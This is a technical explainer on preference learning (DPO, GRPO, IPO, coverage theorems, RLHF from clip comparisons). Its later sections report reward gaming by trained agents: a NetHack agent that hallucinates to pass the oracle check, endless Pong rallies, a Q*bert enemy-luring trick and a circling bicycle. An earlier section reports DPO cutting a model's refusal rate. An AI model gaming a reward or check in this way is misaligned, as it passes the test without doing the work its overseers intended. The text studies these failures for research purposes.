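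Rafailov and colleagues offer an illustration as evidence. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and made a second version with two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management job instead of an entry-level one. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model differed between the two versions at both errors and were about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the researchers planted the errors in a short text, and they call for a larger study.

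If two attempts begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical in s_c and s_r and cancel exactly, so the update starts where the attempts diverge. A pair that branches late in a solution therefore narrows down the possible causes of failure far more than two solutions that differ from the first line onward, though it still treats everything after the branch as one block.

Developers can also build pairs from individual steps. Truong and colleagues matched similar steps in a better and a worse attempt and added a DPO-style loss for each match. On the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 30.0% with whole-attempt pairs to 43.3% with the added step pairs, a gain of only four problems. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, accuracy rose from 21.3% to 36.2%. Nobody judged the individual steps, so a sound step in the worse attempt still counted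 as the rejected half of its pair.

### The same differences inside GRPO

By the group-standard-deviation identity, GRPO's update with pass/fail rewards is σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, times the average of s_c − s_r over every pair of a success and a failure. This puts GRPO and DPO in the same form:

GRPO: average over pairs of σ × (s_c − s_r)

DPO: average over pairs of β × w × (s_c − s_r)

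Truong and colleagues prove that the two gradients combine the same differences and vary only in the positive weights they give them. The proof treats each attempt as a whole and leaves out GRPO's clipping.

At the start of DPO training, all the weights w are one half. If DPO uses every pair from a group of fresh attempts, its first update therefore points in the same direction as GRPO's. The choice of pairs affects how much each group counts, as the choice of normalization does in GRPO. If a developer pools all the pairs from many groups, a group with k successes in G attempts contributes k(G−k) pairs. This number is proportional to σ², which is the multiplier in Dr. GRPO, the variant that skips the division by σ. If the developer instead draws one pair from each group that has both a success and a failure, a group with a single success counts as much as an evenly split one.

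GRPO most closely resembles training on a preference pair when each group has two attempts. If one succeeds and the other fails, their advantages are +1 and −1, and GRPO's update is half of s_c − s_r. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to explain a reported result that groups of two can match groups of 16. It adds that groups of two work best when between 30% and 70% of attempts succeed. At a success rate of p = 0.1, 82% of such groups would produce no update because both attempts would have the same outcome.

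The methods differ after the first update. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the pairwise form with clipping included. With a clipping limit of 0.2, GRPO stops raising the probability of a success once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the attempt was sampled, and stops lowering the probability of a failure once it falls to 0.8 times that value. These limits reset with each new batch. DPO reduces the weight on a pair gradually, and measures change from a reference policy that normally stays fixed throughout training.

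A similar identity holds for any numerical rewards, as a little algebra shows:

GRPO update = (1 / (G²σ)) × sum over all pairs of (rᵢ − rⱼ) × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

GRPO therefore compares every pair in the group and weights each comparison by the gap in reward. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same update as a first step towards a target distribution over the group's attempts, proportional to exp(r/σ). For the eight failures with progress scores, the target puts 52% of the probability on the attempt that scored 3/4 and 3% on each attempt that scored 0. Dr. GRPO and other variants keep the order of the rewards and change only how sharply the target favours the best attempt.

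In a silent group, all attempts have the same score, so neither GRPO nor DPO gets a training signal. Switching from GRPO to DPO therefore does not help with a problem on which every attempt fails, unless the developer also adds a finer score or attempts from another source. When all the scores tied, Truong and colleagues sampled four more attempts, and they skipped the problem for that update if the tie remained.

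### When both attempts become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even as the chosen attempt becomes less probable, as long as the rejected attempt's probability falls by a larger factor. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability must go to other attempts, possibly ones that nobody has labeled.

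A small step along s_c − s_r changes the chosen attempt's log-probability in proportion to

|s_c|² − s_c · s_r

The dot product s_c · s_r is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. If it exceeds the squared length of s_c, the chosen attempt loses probability. For example, if s_c = (1, 0) and s_r = (2, 1), a step of size 0.1 along s_c − s_r = (−1, −1) lowers the chosen log-probability by 0.1 and the rejected one by 0.3. The gap grows by 0.2, as it should under DPO, but both attempts become less likely. This happens in neural networks because attempts share parameters. With a single pair, it could not happen to a policy that stored a separate number for every attempt.

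Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training a model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of words. They gave the model a statement and asked for a one-word reply about whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. Their analysis suggests that this happens because the update follows the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two words. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they have in common, and what remains can point towards words with the opposite meaning.

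The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues offered an earlier explanation based on the choice of reference policy. Averaged over the reference policy's own attempts, the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) equals minus a KL divergence, so it must fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference. Developers often make the reference policy by first training it to imitate the chosen attempts. Its typical attempts then resemble the chosen ones, so the chosen attempts must also lose probability on average. In the summarization runs by Rafailov and colleagues, the chosen attempts lost probability with this imitation stage but not without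 it. But Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped the stage, so the choice of reference policy can be only part of the explanation.

The usual repair adds a term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen attempt:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−βd)) − α × ln π(chosen)

In the example with two-dimensional vectors, with β = 0.1 and w = 1/2, any α above 0.05 makes the chosen attempt more likely again. However, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) constructs a case in which DPO lowers the probability of both attempts and DPO with the added term also fails. The term also trains the policy to imitate the chosen attempt, which is harmless when that attempt is correct, but when both attempts failed, it trains the policy to reproduce the better failure.

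In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues scored each pair for similarity with a formula of the same form as the expression above, but with the model's internal representations of the two attempts in place of the score vectors. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than the likelihood term did. However, the filter may also remove the pairs most useful for credit assignment, in which a success and a near miss share most of their steps. This may be a serious loss when successes are rare. Shared wording alone does not show whether the filter would remove a pair, since token-based measures failed to identify the harmful pairs.

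### Labels without noise

If judges prefer the same attempt 75% of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, and rises beyond that. If the label always goes the same way, no finite margin minimizes the loss, because ln(1 + exp(−βd)) keeps falling as d grows. A larger β does not help, because the best value of d is infinite for every β. The penalty for leaving the reference policy, which motivated the derivation, then no longer limits how far the trained policy moves. Such consistent labels are normal in tasks with pass/fail rewards, because a program that checks answers to mathematics problems returns the same label every time, unlike a human judge, who may change their mind.

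The danger builds slowly because w shrinks as the margin grows. If the length of s_c − s_r stays the same, the margin grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so a short training run may end before problems appear. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that a separately trained reward model acts as a restraint, which DPO loses by removing that model.

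Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. IPO drops the hidden reward and instead maximizes the probability that the policy's attempt is preferred to one from a fixed policy, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this probability cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL penalty. IPO can also represent circular preferences, which Bradley-Terry cannot.

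The best policy under this goal is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(q(y)/τ), where q(y) is the probability that y beats the fixed policy's attempt. Suppose there are only two possible attempts, the fixed policy produces each half the time, and one always beats the other. An attempt counts as beating itself half the time, so q is 3/4 for the better attempt and 1/4 for the worse. Their difference is 1/2, and the log-odds should rise by 1/(2τ). The IPO loss makes that the target:

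loss = (d − 1/(2τ))²

Once d passes the target, the gradient reverses and pulls the policy back. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 for labels without noise. If the labels agree 75% of the time, the best value of d falls to 2.5. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the best value would be infinite in the first case and 11 in the second.

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two attempts' probabilities but not each probability separately. IPO therefore doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues observed under IPO too.

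The fixed target can also be too low when success is rare. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the margin has to overcome any lead the reference policy gives the rejected attempt. In the multiplication example, where the model either writes out the steps or guesses, a target of 5 multiplies the odds of success by about 148. That raises a success probability of 1% to about 60%, but raises 0.1% to only about 13%. A smaller τ raises the target but also weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference policy, so a developer has to consider the starting success rate when choosing τ.

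## What the theorems guarantee for preference feedback

Theorists use bounds to describe how many attempts a learner needs in total, which the algebra of single updates does not show. An upper bound is a number of attempts that is enough for a particular algorithm, and a lower bound is a number that no algorithm in a given class can beat on the worst task. Most bounds for preferences assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the learner's model can represent the truth.

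### End rewards, pairs and step rewards

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that sees only the total reward at the end of each attempt. Their bound depends on coverability, which measures how many substantially different situations the policies under consideration can reach. It is the smallest number C for which one fixed way of sampling situations and actions gives each at least 1/C of the probability that any policy could give it. A free choice among ten unrelated buttons has a coverability of ten. For a task with H steps, the number of attempts that suffices to come within ε of the best policy is, up to logarithmic factors, on the order of

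C × d × H³ / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the functions the learner fits. This is within about a factor of H of the comparable bound for a learner that sees a reward at every step.

The algorithm has to fit rewards and values together. Suppose the first step of a task gives a reward of 0.20, and the second gives 0.20 for action A and 0.19 for action B. A learner that has only tried B has seen a total of 0.39. Rewards of 0 for the first step, 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B would fit that total equally well. A learner that settles on these estimates before choosing its actions will always pick B and lose 0.01 each time. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues favours the estimates with the higher achievable total, so it tries A and observes the actual total. This principle, called optimism, lets the algorithm use attempts efficiently, but the optimization it requires is impractical in general.

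Chen and colleagues then replaced the end rewards with pairwise preferences and proved a bound with the same dependence on coverability, number of steps and accuracy. Using preferences introduces a constant, 4e^(2b)/b² in their proof, where b measures how sharp the labels are, meaning how strongly a difference in total reward affects the label. The constant is about 30 at b = 1 and about 3,500 at b = 5. It is large in the bound when labels are vague, because they are noisy, and also when they are very sharp, because a judge who nearly always picks the better attempt reveals little about how much better it was.

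Neither kind of feedback can always replace step rewards. Chen and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which the learner picks a direction a from a long list, and one direction on the list, v, is the right one. Writing a · v for the dot product, which is 1 when a = v and at most 2/3 for every other direction on the list, the rewards are

first step: (1 + a · v + max(0, a · v − 2/3)) / 3

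second step: (1 − a · v) / 3

total: 2/3 + max(0, a · v − 2/3) / 3

Each step's reward shows how close the guess was, but the two a · v terms cancel in the total. The total is 2/3 for every wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one. A learner that sees only totals has to search through the list, which in d dimensions can hold about 1.5^(d/2) directions, or some 640 million when d is 100. With step rewards, the number of attempts grows only with d², which is 10,000 when d is 100.

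A Bradley-Terry label depends only on the two total rewards, so if both directions are wrong, either is equally likely to be preferred. Learning from pairs therefore requires the same search as learning from end rewards. Pairs can replace end rewards, but they can replace step rewards only if the judge examines the steps and bases the label on them.

This result is consistent with the upper bound, which is also enormous because the task's coverability equals the length of the list. Step rewards let the learner do better by using the geometry of the directions.

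### Learning from stored attempts

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study the same question for a fixed dataset. Each step earns between 0 and 1, the dataset records only a noisy total for each attempt, and a coverage number C measures how much more often the best policy takes any given action in any given situation than the policy that collected the data. About H⁴ × C / ε² attempts are enough. They also prove that the H⁴ is unavoidable, using a chain of steps with two actions each and deterministic transitions. With step rewards, the known lower bound is H³. Replacing the step rewards with one total therefore multiplies the number of attempts needed by about H, or 20 for a task of 20 steps. With preferences between attempts, the bound still contains H⁴, multiplied by constants that depend on how informative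 the comparisons are.

All of this assumes that an attempt's value is the sum of its step rewards. In many tasks with sparse rewards, a single error ruins the attempt, so its value is not a sum. For this all-or-nothing objective, Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when C is at most 2. Under their formula, a 20-step task can require more than 262,000 attempts to bring the expected shortfall below 1/8.

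Good coverage of single steps doesn't help, as a small example shows. Suppose each step has two actions, one of them right, and the stored attempts choose at random. Each right action appears in half of the data, but all of them appear together in only one of every 2^H attempts on average. Every other attempt is labeled zero, and comparing two of those adds no information. The same reward can be written as a sum over steps by giving a reward of 1 at the last step if no error has occurred. The data would then have to cover the situation "no error so far", which random choices almost never reach late in an attempt, so C itself would grow to about 2^H.

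With a progress score that counts the right steps, the label is again a sum, C is still 2, and the bound with H⁴ applies. At 40 steps, H⁴ is about 2.6 million, while 2^H is about a trillion. This is the strongest theoretical argument for comparing failures, but it depends on the score counting the right steps accurately.

### How much the starting model matters

Language models don't start from random choices. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the quality of the start with a coverage coefficient,

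coverage coefficient = the largest value of π*(y) / π_ref(y) over all tasks and attempts y

where π_ref is the reference policy and π* is the best policy under the KL penalty of strength β. It is roughly the number of attempts one must draw from the reference policy before a good one turns up by chance. For a task with pass/fail rewards and a starting success probability of p, the coefficient is e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p × e^(1/β)).

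| Starting success probability | β | Cap, e^(1/β) | Coverage coefficient | Success probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 957 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 22,000 | 21,600 | 2.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.05 | 485 million | 998,000 | 99.8% |

When the penalty is weak enough for π* to succeed nearly always, the coefficient is close to 1/p, the average number of attempts needed for a success. The coefficient can never exceed the cap, because the penalty prevents π* from raising any attempt's probability by a larger factor. A low coefficient can therefore result from a penalty so strong that even the best policy almost always fails, as in the top row.

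Foster and colleagues apply this to plain online DPO, which samples both attempts of each pair from the current policy. On the worst tasks, it needs a number of reward queries at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or the cap e^(R/β), whichever is smaller, where R is the range of the rewards. The underlying example, from *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), has only two actions. The reference policy hardly ever picks the better one, so nearly every pair contains the same action twice and its label carries no information. Deliberately trying both actions would soon show which is better, but with constant probability, online DPO remains at least 1/8 short of the best value for ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

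Online DPO does much better once it has found some successes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that if each batch of fresh pairs is larger than a threshold set by coverage, every update produces a policy with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The total number of pairs needed then grows with ln(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error. Any method that learns only from the starting policy's attempts needs a number of pairs that grows with 1/ε². Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles ln(1/ε) but multiplies 1/ε² by 100.

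Kim and colleagues reconcile this with the discouraging two-action example. That example concerns how long the learner takes to first sample the better action, whereas their theorem assumes batches large enough to get past this stage. Fresh pairs can therefore speed up learning after the first successes without making those successes easier to find.

### Paying for exploration

Xie and colleagues tried to remove the wait with a small change to online DPO called XPO. It draws one attempt of each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, and adds a term to the DPO loss:

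α × sum of ln π(y) over the attempts y drawn from the reference policy

Since training reduces the loss, this term lowers the probability of attempts typical of the reference policy and raises the probability of others. In the two-action example, it makes the familiar action less likely until the policy tries the other one. If the other action is worse, training on the preference labels counteracts this shift.

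The term penalises familiar behaviour, and it follows from the equation behind DPO, r(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β × ln Z. Here β × ln Z is the highest value any policy can reach under the KL penalty. For an attempt whose reward is fixed, a lower log-ratio means a higher ln Z. Giving familiar attempts less probability is therefore optimistic too, because it amounts to assuming that better attempts exist elsewhere.

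XPO's bound depends on coverability instead of the starting model's coverage. With two actions, coverability is at most two, however rarely the reference policy picks the better one. For policies that are linear in d known features of an attempt, Foster and colleagues put the data requirement at about d²/ε². The improvement needs this kind of structure, in which testing one answer gives information about others. If the possible answers are as unrelated as the ten buttons, coverability equals the number of answers, and optimism has no shared structure to use.

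The error in the original bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), so the number of pairs needed contains a factor of e^(4R), which is about 163,000 at R = 3. Xie and colleagues noted that all earlier guarantees under the Bradley-Terry model had such an exponential factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) removed it by directing comparisons at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. The proof covers a finite set of separate actions, and the method's cumulative loss after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). At β = 1, reducing the average loss tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times under the usual square-root rate.

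Using fewer reward queries doesn't necessarily reduce computation. Foster and colleagues count reward queries separately from samples drawn from a policy. They hide one good answer among many, and the learner can reach answers only by sampling. It can search blindly through the possible parameter settings, or it can sample the reference policy a number of times about equal to the coverage coefficient. When there are enough features to make the blind search infeasible, the number of samples must grow with the coefficient, up to a cap exponential in 1/β, unless the learner queries rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. XPO does not avoid this computational burden. Its added term makes the loss non-convex, and nobody knows how to minimize it in polynomial time, even for linear policies.

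Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that keeps the number of reward queries low without reducing the computation required. It draws many pairs from the reference policy and requests rewards only when the two attempts differ in a way that the pairs already scored do not cover. The number of queries stays polynomial in d and 1/β, while the number of samples is proportional to the coverage coefficient. This tradeoff is useful when people supply the labels or a proof takes hours to check, but not for school mathematics, where checking an answer takes far less computation than generating it.

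Exploring step by step can reduce the computation as well. If the learner can return to any point in an attempt and the best policy has a suitably simple form at each step, a coefficient for single steps replaces the one for whole answers. In the earlier ten-step task, with even odds at each step, a best policy that makes no errors has a coefficient of about 1,000 for whole answers and two for single steps.

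### When pair counts reverse a ranking

Good coverage and unlimited data still don't guarantee that DPO ranks the answers correctly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions

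A : B : C = e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1

It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Because there is only one parameter, making A more likely always makes B less likely.

The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A beats C in 73% of comparisons, B beats A in 73%, and B beats C in 88%. Pairs of A and C push θ up, since A is the better of the two, and pairs containing B push it down. At the start, the pushes balance when

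0.231 × n_AC = 0.462 × n_AB + 0.381 × n_BC

where each n is the number of pairs of that kind. The middle coefficient is doubled because a change in θ moves A and B in opposite directions. If there are equally many pairs of the two kinds that contain B, DPO moves towards the wrong answer once A–C pairs outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to 1. Solving for the minimum of the loss at β = 1 gives these policies:

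| Pairs A–C : A–B : B–C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |

With the unbalanced data, the best answer becomes the least likely and the policy ends up worse than it began. More pairs in the same proportions would not help, because the table is already calculated from exact label frequencies. A policy that could set all three probabilities freely would avoid this problem because it could satisfy every comparison at once. When the policy can't represent the true rewards, DPO finds the closest fit, and the pair counts determine which errors matter most. A method that first learned the rewards accurately and then optimized the policy would not lower the average reward.

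In a dataset with many failures and few successes, the pair counts alone would be more than enough to create this risk. Let B be a success, A a better failure and C a worse one, and let p be the probability of success. If failures divide evenly between A and C and a developer pairs attempts at random, the ratio of A–C pairs to either A–B or B–C pairs is (1−p)/(2p). At a success probability of 1%, that is about 50 to 1. If the labels are always right, the reversal is slightly easier because the threshold falls to 3 to 1. The data exceed that threshold whenever p is below one in seven.

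The reversal also requires that whatever makes the policy more likely to produce the better failure makes it less likely to succeed. This could happen when a proof attempt gets far along a dead end. Learning from a near miss that shares most of its steps with a correct solution should instead make success more likely, because the correct solution uses those steps too. Pass/fail labels avoid this reversal because they produce no pairs of two failures, but they also lose the information in those pairs. A developer who uses progress scores can instead limit the number of failure-only pairs or give more weight to pairs that contain a success.

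Gopalan and colleagues propose a different fix, AuxDPO, which gives each attempt in the data an extra adjustable number to account for the part of its reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This large improvement doesn't establish that unequal pair counts had caused DPO to reverse any rankings.

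Whether learning a separate reward model works better than DPO depends on which model is too limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) proved that learning a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the best policy. Collecting fresh pairs does not always close the gap. DPO has the advantage when the policy model can represent the best policy but the reward model can't represent the true reward. Their experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with both predictions.

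Shi and colleagues also found that DPO can need more data than training a reward model. If the true reward depends on only k of d features, a reward model's squared error can shrink as k × ln(d)/n with n pairs, while DPO's shrinks as d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, DPO's error is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. They call such a reward "sparse" because few features matter, but it can still be high on every attempt.

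### From the theorems to large networks

Most of these proofs describe learners much simpler than a language model in training. The linear policies that Foster and colleagues study correspond to a network in which only the last layer changes. They cite some evidence that fine-tuning a large network behaves similarly, but the proofs don't cover changes to the network's internal representations. The theorems also generally assume that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss, whereas developers stop after a limited number of gradient steps. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that exploration bonuses usually involve averages over the current policy's attempts, which are hard to estimate from stored data with limited coverage.

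The numbers in these bounds are also a limited guide to practice. The two-action lower bound applies only when β is below about 0.087, which excludes DPO's original default of 0.1. At β = 0.05, it rules out success only in the first six rounds. Upper bounds with factors such as e^(4R) are equally unhelpful for estimating the size of a real dataset. The dependence on coverage carries over better, because a developer can measure coverage. On a pass/fail task with a weak penalty, the coverage coefficient is about 1/p, where p is the starting model's success rate. If 1,000 attempts by that model contain no success, p is probably below 0.003 and the coefficient above 300.

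## Experiments in games and simulated control

In theory, comparisons can replace step rewards only if the judge looks at the steps. Researchers working with games and simulated robots met this condition by having a judge compare short clips of attempts. A network learned a reward from these comparisons, and the policy received that reward at every step.

### A reward learned from short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a policy attempting a task and asked which was better. They trained a network to score each step so that the clips' total scores predicted people's answers under the Bradley-Terry model. At the same time, they used a policy gradient method to train the policy to earn high scores from this network, without ever giving the policy the task's true reward. The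 policy's new attempts supplied the next clips.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, the agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy gets feedback sooner.

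Seven Atari games were harder. Agents trained on 3,300 comparisons from the simulated judge matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward in Beam Rider and Pong, but they never did so in Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent could not get past the first level of Q\*bert. Each result from human comparisons comes from a single training run.

The racing game Enduro is the closest of these to a sparse-reward problem, because an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car. Comparisons from the simulated judge had the same problem, because they were based only on the true reward. People could recognise progress towards passing a car and preferred clips that showed any of it, so the agent trained on their answers outperformed the one trained on the true reward.

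Christiano and colleagues also nearly isolated the effect of pairing. They had the simulated judge report each clip's total reward instead of comparing clips, and trained the network to predict that total. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because rewards there vary widely in scale, which makes the totals hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

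### How comparisons reach states that nobody compared

Suppose people prefer clips of a robot standing to clips of it lying down. To predict their answers, the network needs a feature that separates the two, such as the height of the torso. It will then give a high score to an upright robot even in positions that weren't in any clip. This generalization is why Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The policy can make millions more attempts, and the network scores every step without more human work.

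DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a reward model. It changes the probabilities of the actions in the compared attempts, and affects behaviour elsewhere only through the policy network's own generalization. In standard DPO, a new attempt provides no training signal until somebody labels it, but the developer doesn't have to train a second network and there is no learned reward for the policy to exploit.

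A policy trained on a learned reward can also outperform the attempts that reward was learned from. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this with a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 attempts by an agent at successive stages of training and ranked them by score. Twelve attempts make only 66 pairs, so for seven of the games they cut the attempts into 6,000 pairs of clips and gave each clip the rank of its attempt. Some of those labels must be wrong, since a poor attempt can contain a good passage. They also required the clip from the better attempt to start no earlier than the other clip, which encourages the network to score later stages of a game more highly.

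An agent trained on the resulting reward beat the best of the 12 demonstrations in seven of the eight games. It scored 221 on Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 3,336 on Beam Rider, where the best scored 1,332. BCO and GAIL, which imitate demonstrations, each did worse than T-REX in seven of the eight games. These figures are for the best of three training runs. On Hero, T-REX scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

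The largest gain, from 800 to 32,346 on Q\*bert, is poor evidence for extrapolation. The learned reward tracked the true score badly in that game, and the agent had learned to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. Brown and colleagues found accurate extrapolation in five of the games.

T-REX tolerated wrong labels fairly well. In a simulated hopping task, performance held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations from video, their pairwise rankings were between 63% and 88% accurate, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

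However, demonstrations can be ranked by score only if their scores differ. On Enduro, the agent that produced the demonstrations scored nothing for its first 3,000 training steps, so Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from later in the run. On Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for sparse rewards, they used games played by human novices, and T-REX did not beat the best score among them.

### A language model as the judge

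*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human judge with a language model and tested the method in NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon. About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." For each of 500,000 pairs of these messages, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose the message that suggested better play, or neither. A network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent received it whenever a message appeared.

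In two of the tasks, the game gives a reward only when the agent reaches the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, and neither did agents with random network distillation, a standard bonus for unfamiliar observations. Motif made substantial progress, even without the game's reward. A control version that gave every message the same reward was not competitive, so the language model's preferences must have mattered.

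Opening a door earns no points in NetHack, but it often leads somewhere new, and the language model preferred messages about opening doors. The agent could therefore learn to open doors before it had found anything behind one. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subtasks, gives a reason to ask for comparisons instead of scores: a language model asked for a reward directly may recognize success reliably but often judges intermediate states too coarsely.

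Motif's performance barely fell with 100,000 pairs but collapsed with a few tens of thousands. The messages in those pairs came from agents that had trained for up to a billion steps on the game's score. Like the T-REX demonstrations, they covered situations that an untrained agent would seldom reach.

### Agents that exploited the reward

When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the resulting reward in Pong sometimes taught the agent to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward network had learned from clips of early play and captured only part of the goal, and the missing part mattered in situations the policy reached as it improved. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this. T-REX, which never refreshes its comparisons, developed a similar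 fault in Pong, where its reward favored long matches that neither side clearly won.

Motif's learned reward could trap the agent in endless loops. The language model favoured messages about handling weapons and armour, which is sensible in NetHack, but in one task the agent had no actions for using such objects and kept trying to use them anyway. To prevent these loops, Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by the cube of the number of times it had already appeared in that game.

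In a better-known exploit, an agent trained with Motif took advantage of the game's own success check. NetHack's hardest task requires the agent to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. The agent trained with Motif and the game's reward passed the check in about 30% of attempts, where earlier methods without human demonstrations had made no meaningful progress, but it almost never left the first level. It killed a particular monster, ate the corpse, began to hallucinate, and waited next to another creature until that creature appeared to be the oracle, which the check counted as finding the oracle.

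*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that earlier algorithms had not found this trick, possibly because they explored less. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting successes during hallucination, Motif still solved the task, but less often. When the judge's prompt was reworded, the agent learned to go down and look for the real oracle, so a small change in the preferences changed the strategy.

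### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Loops like Motif's are an old problem in reward shaping, the practice of adding hand-designed rewards for progress. Klassen (2016) gives a small example in lecture slides. A bicycle moves along a row of positions, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth gains a point each time, and enough repetitions earn more than reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported that a simulated bicycle with a reward of this kind rode in circles around its starting point.

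Ng, Harada and Russell gave the standard remedy in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1 and reduces the value of later rewards. The added rewards then nearly all cancel. Over an attempt of T steps they sum to

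γ^T × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(first state) under any policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For the bicycle, moving back now loses 3 extra points, and each trip back and forth loses 2 points overall. The 1999 paper also proves that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer assumes more about the environment.

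The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and a poor potential can still slow learning. As Klassen explains, the ideal potential is the highest total reward achievable from each state. In a pass/fail task without discounting, that is the best achievable probability of success, which a perfect progress score would equal. If a mistake lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.3, the policy loses 0.5 immediately rather than after the attempt fails.

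But this kind of shaping doesn't help GRPO learn from a group of attempts that all earn the same total reward. GRPO compares the totals of attempts that start from the same state, and without discounting, shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(first state), to each total, so equal totals stay equal. Shaping helps only a learner that uses rewards from individual steps. Giving failed attempts different final potentials would make their totals differ, but it would also give up the guarantee.

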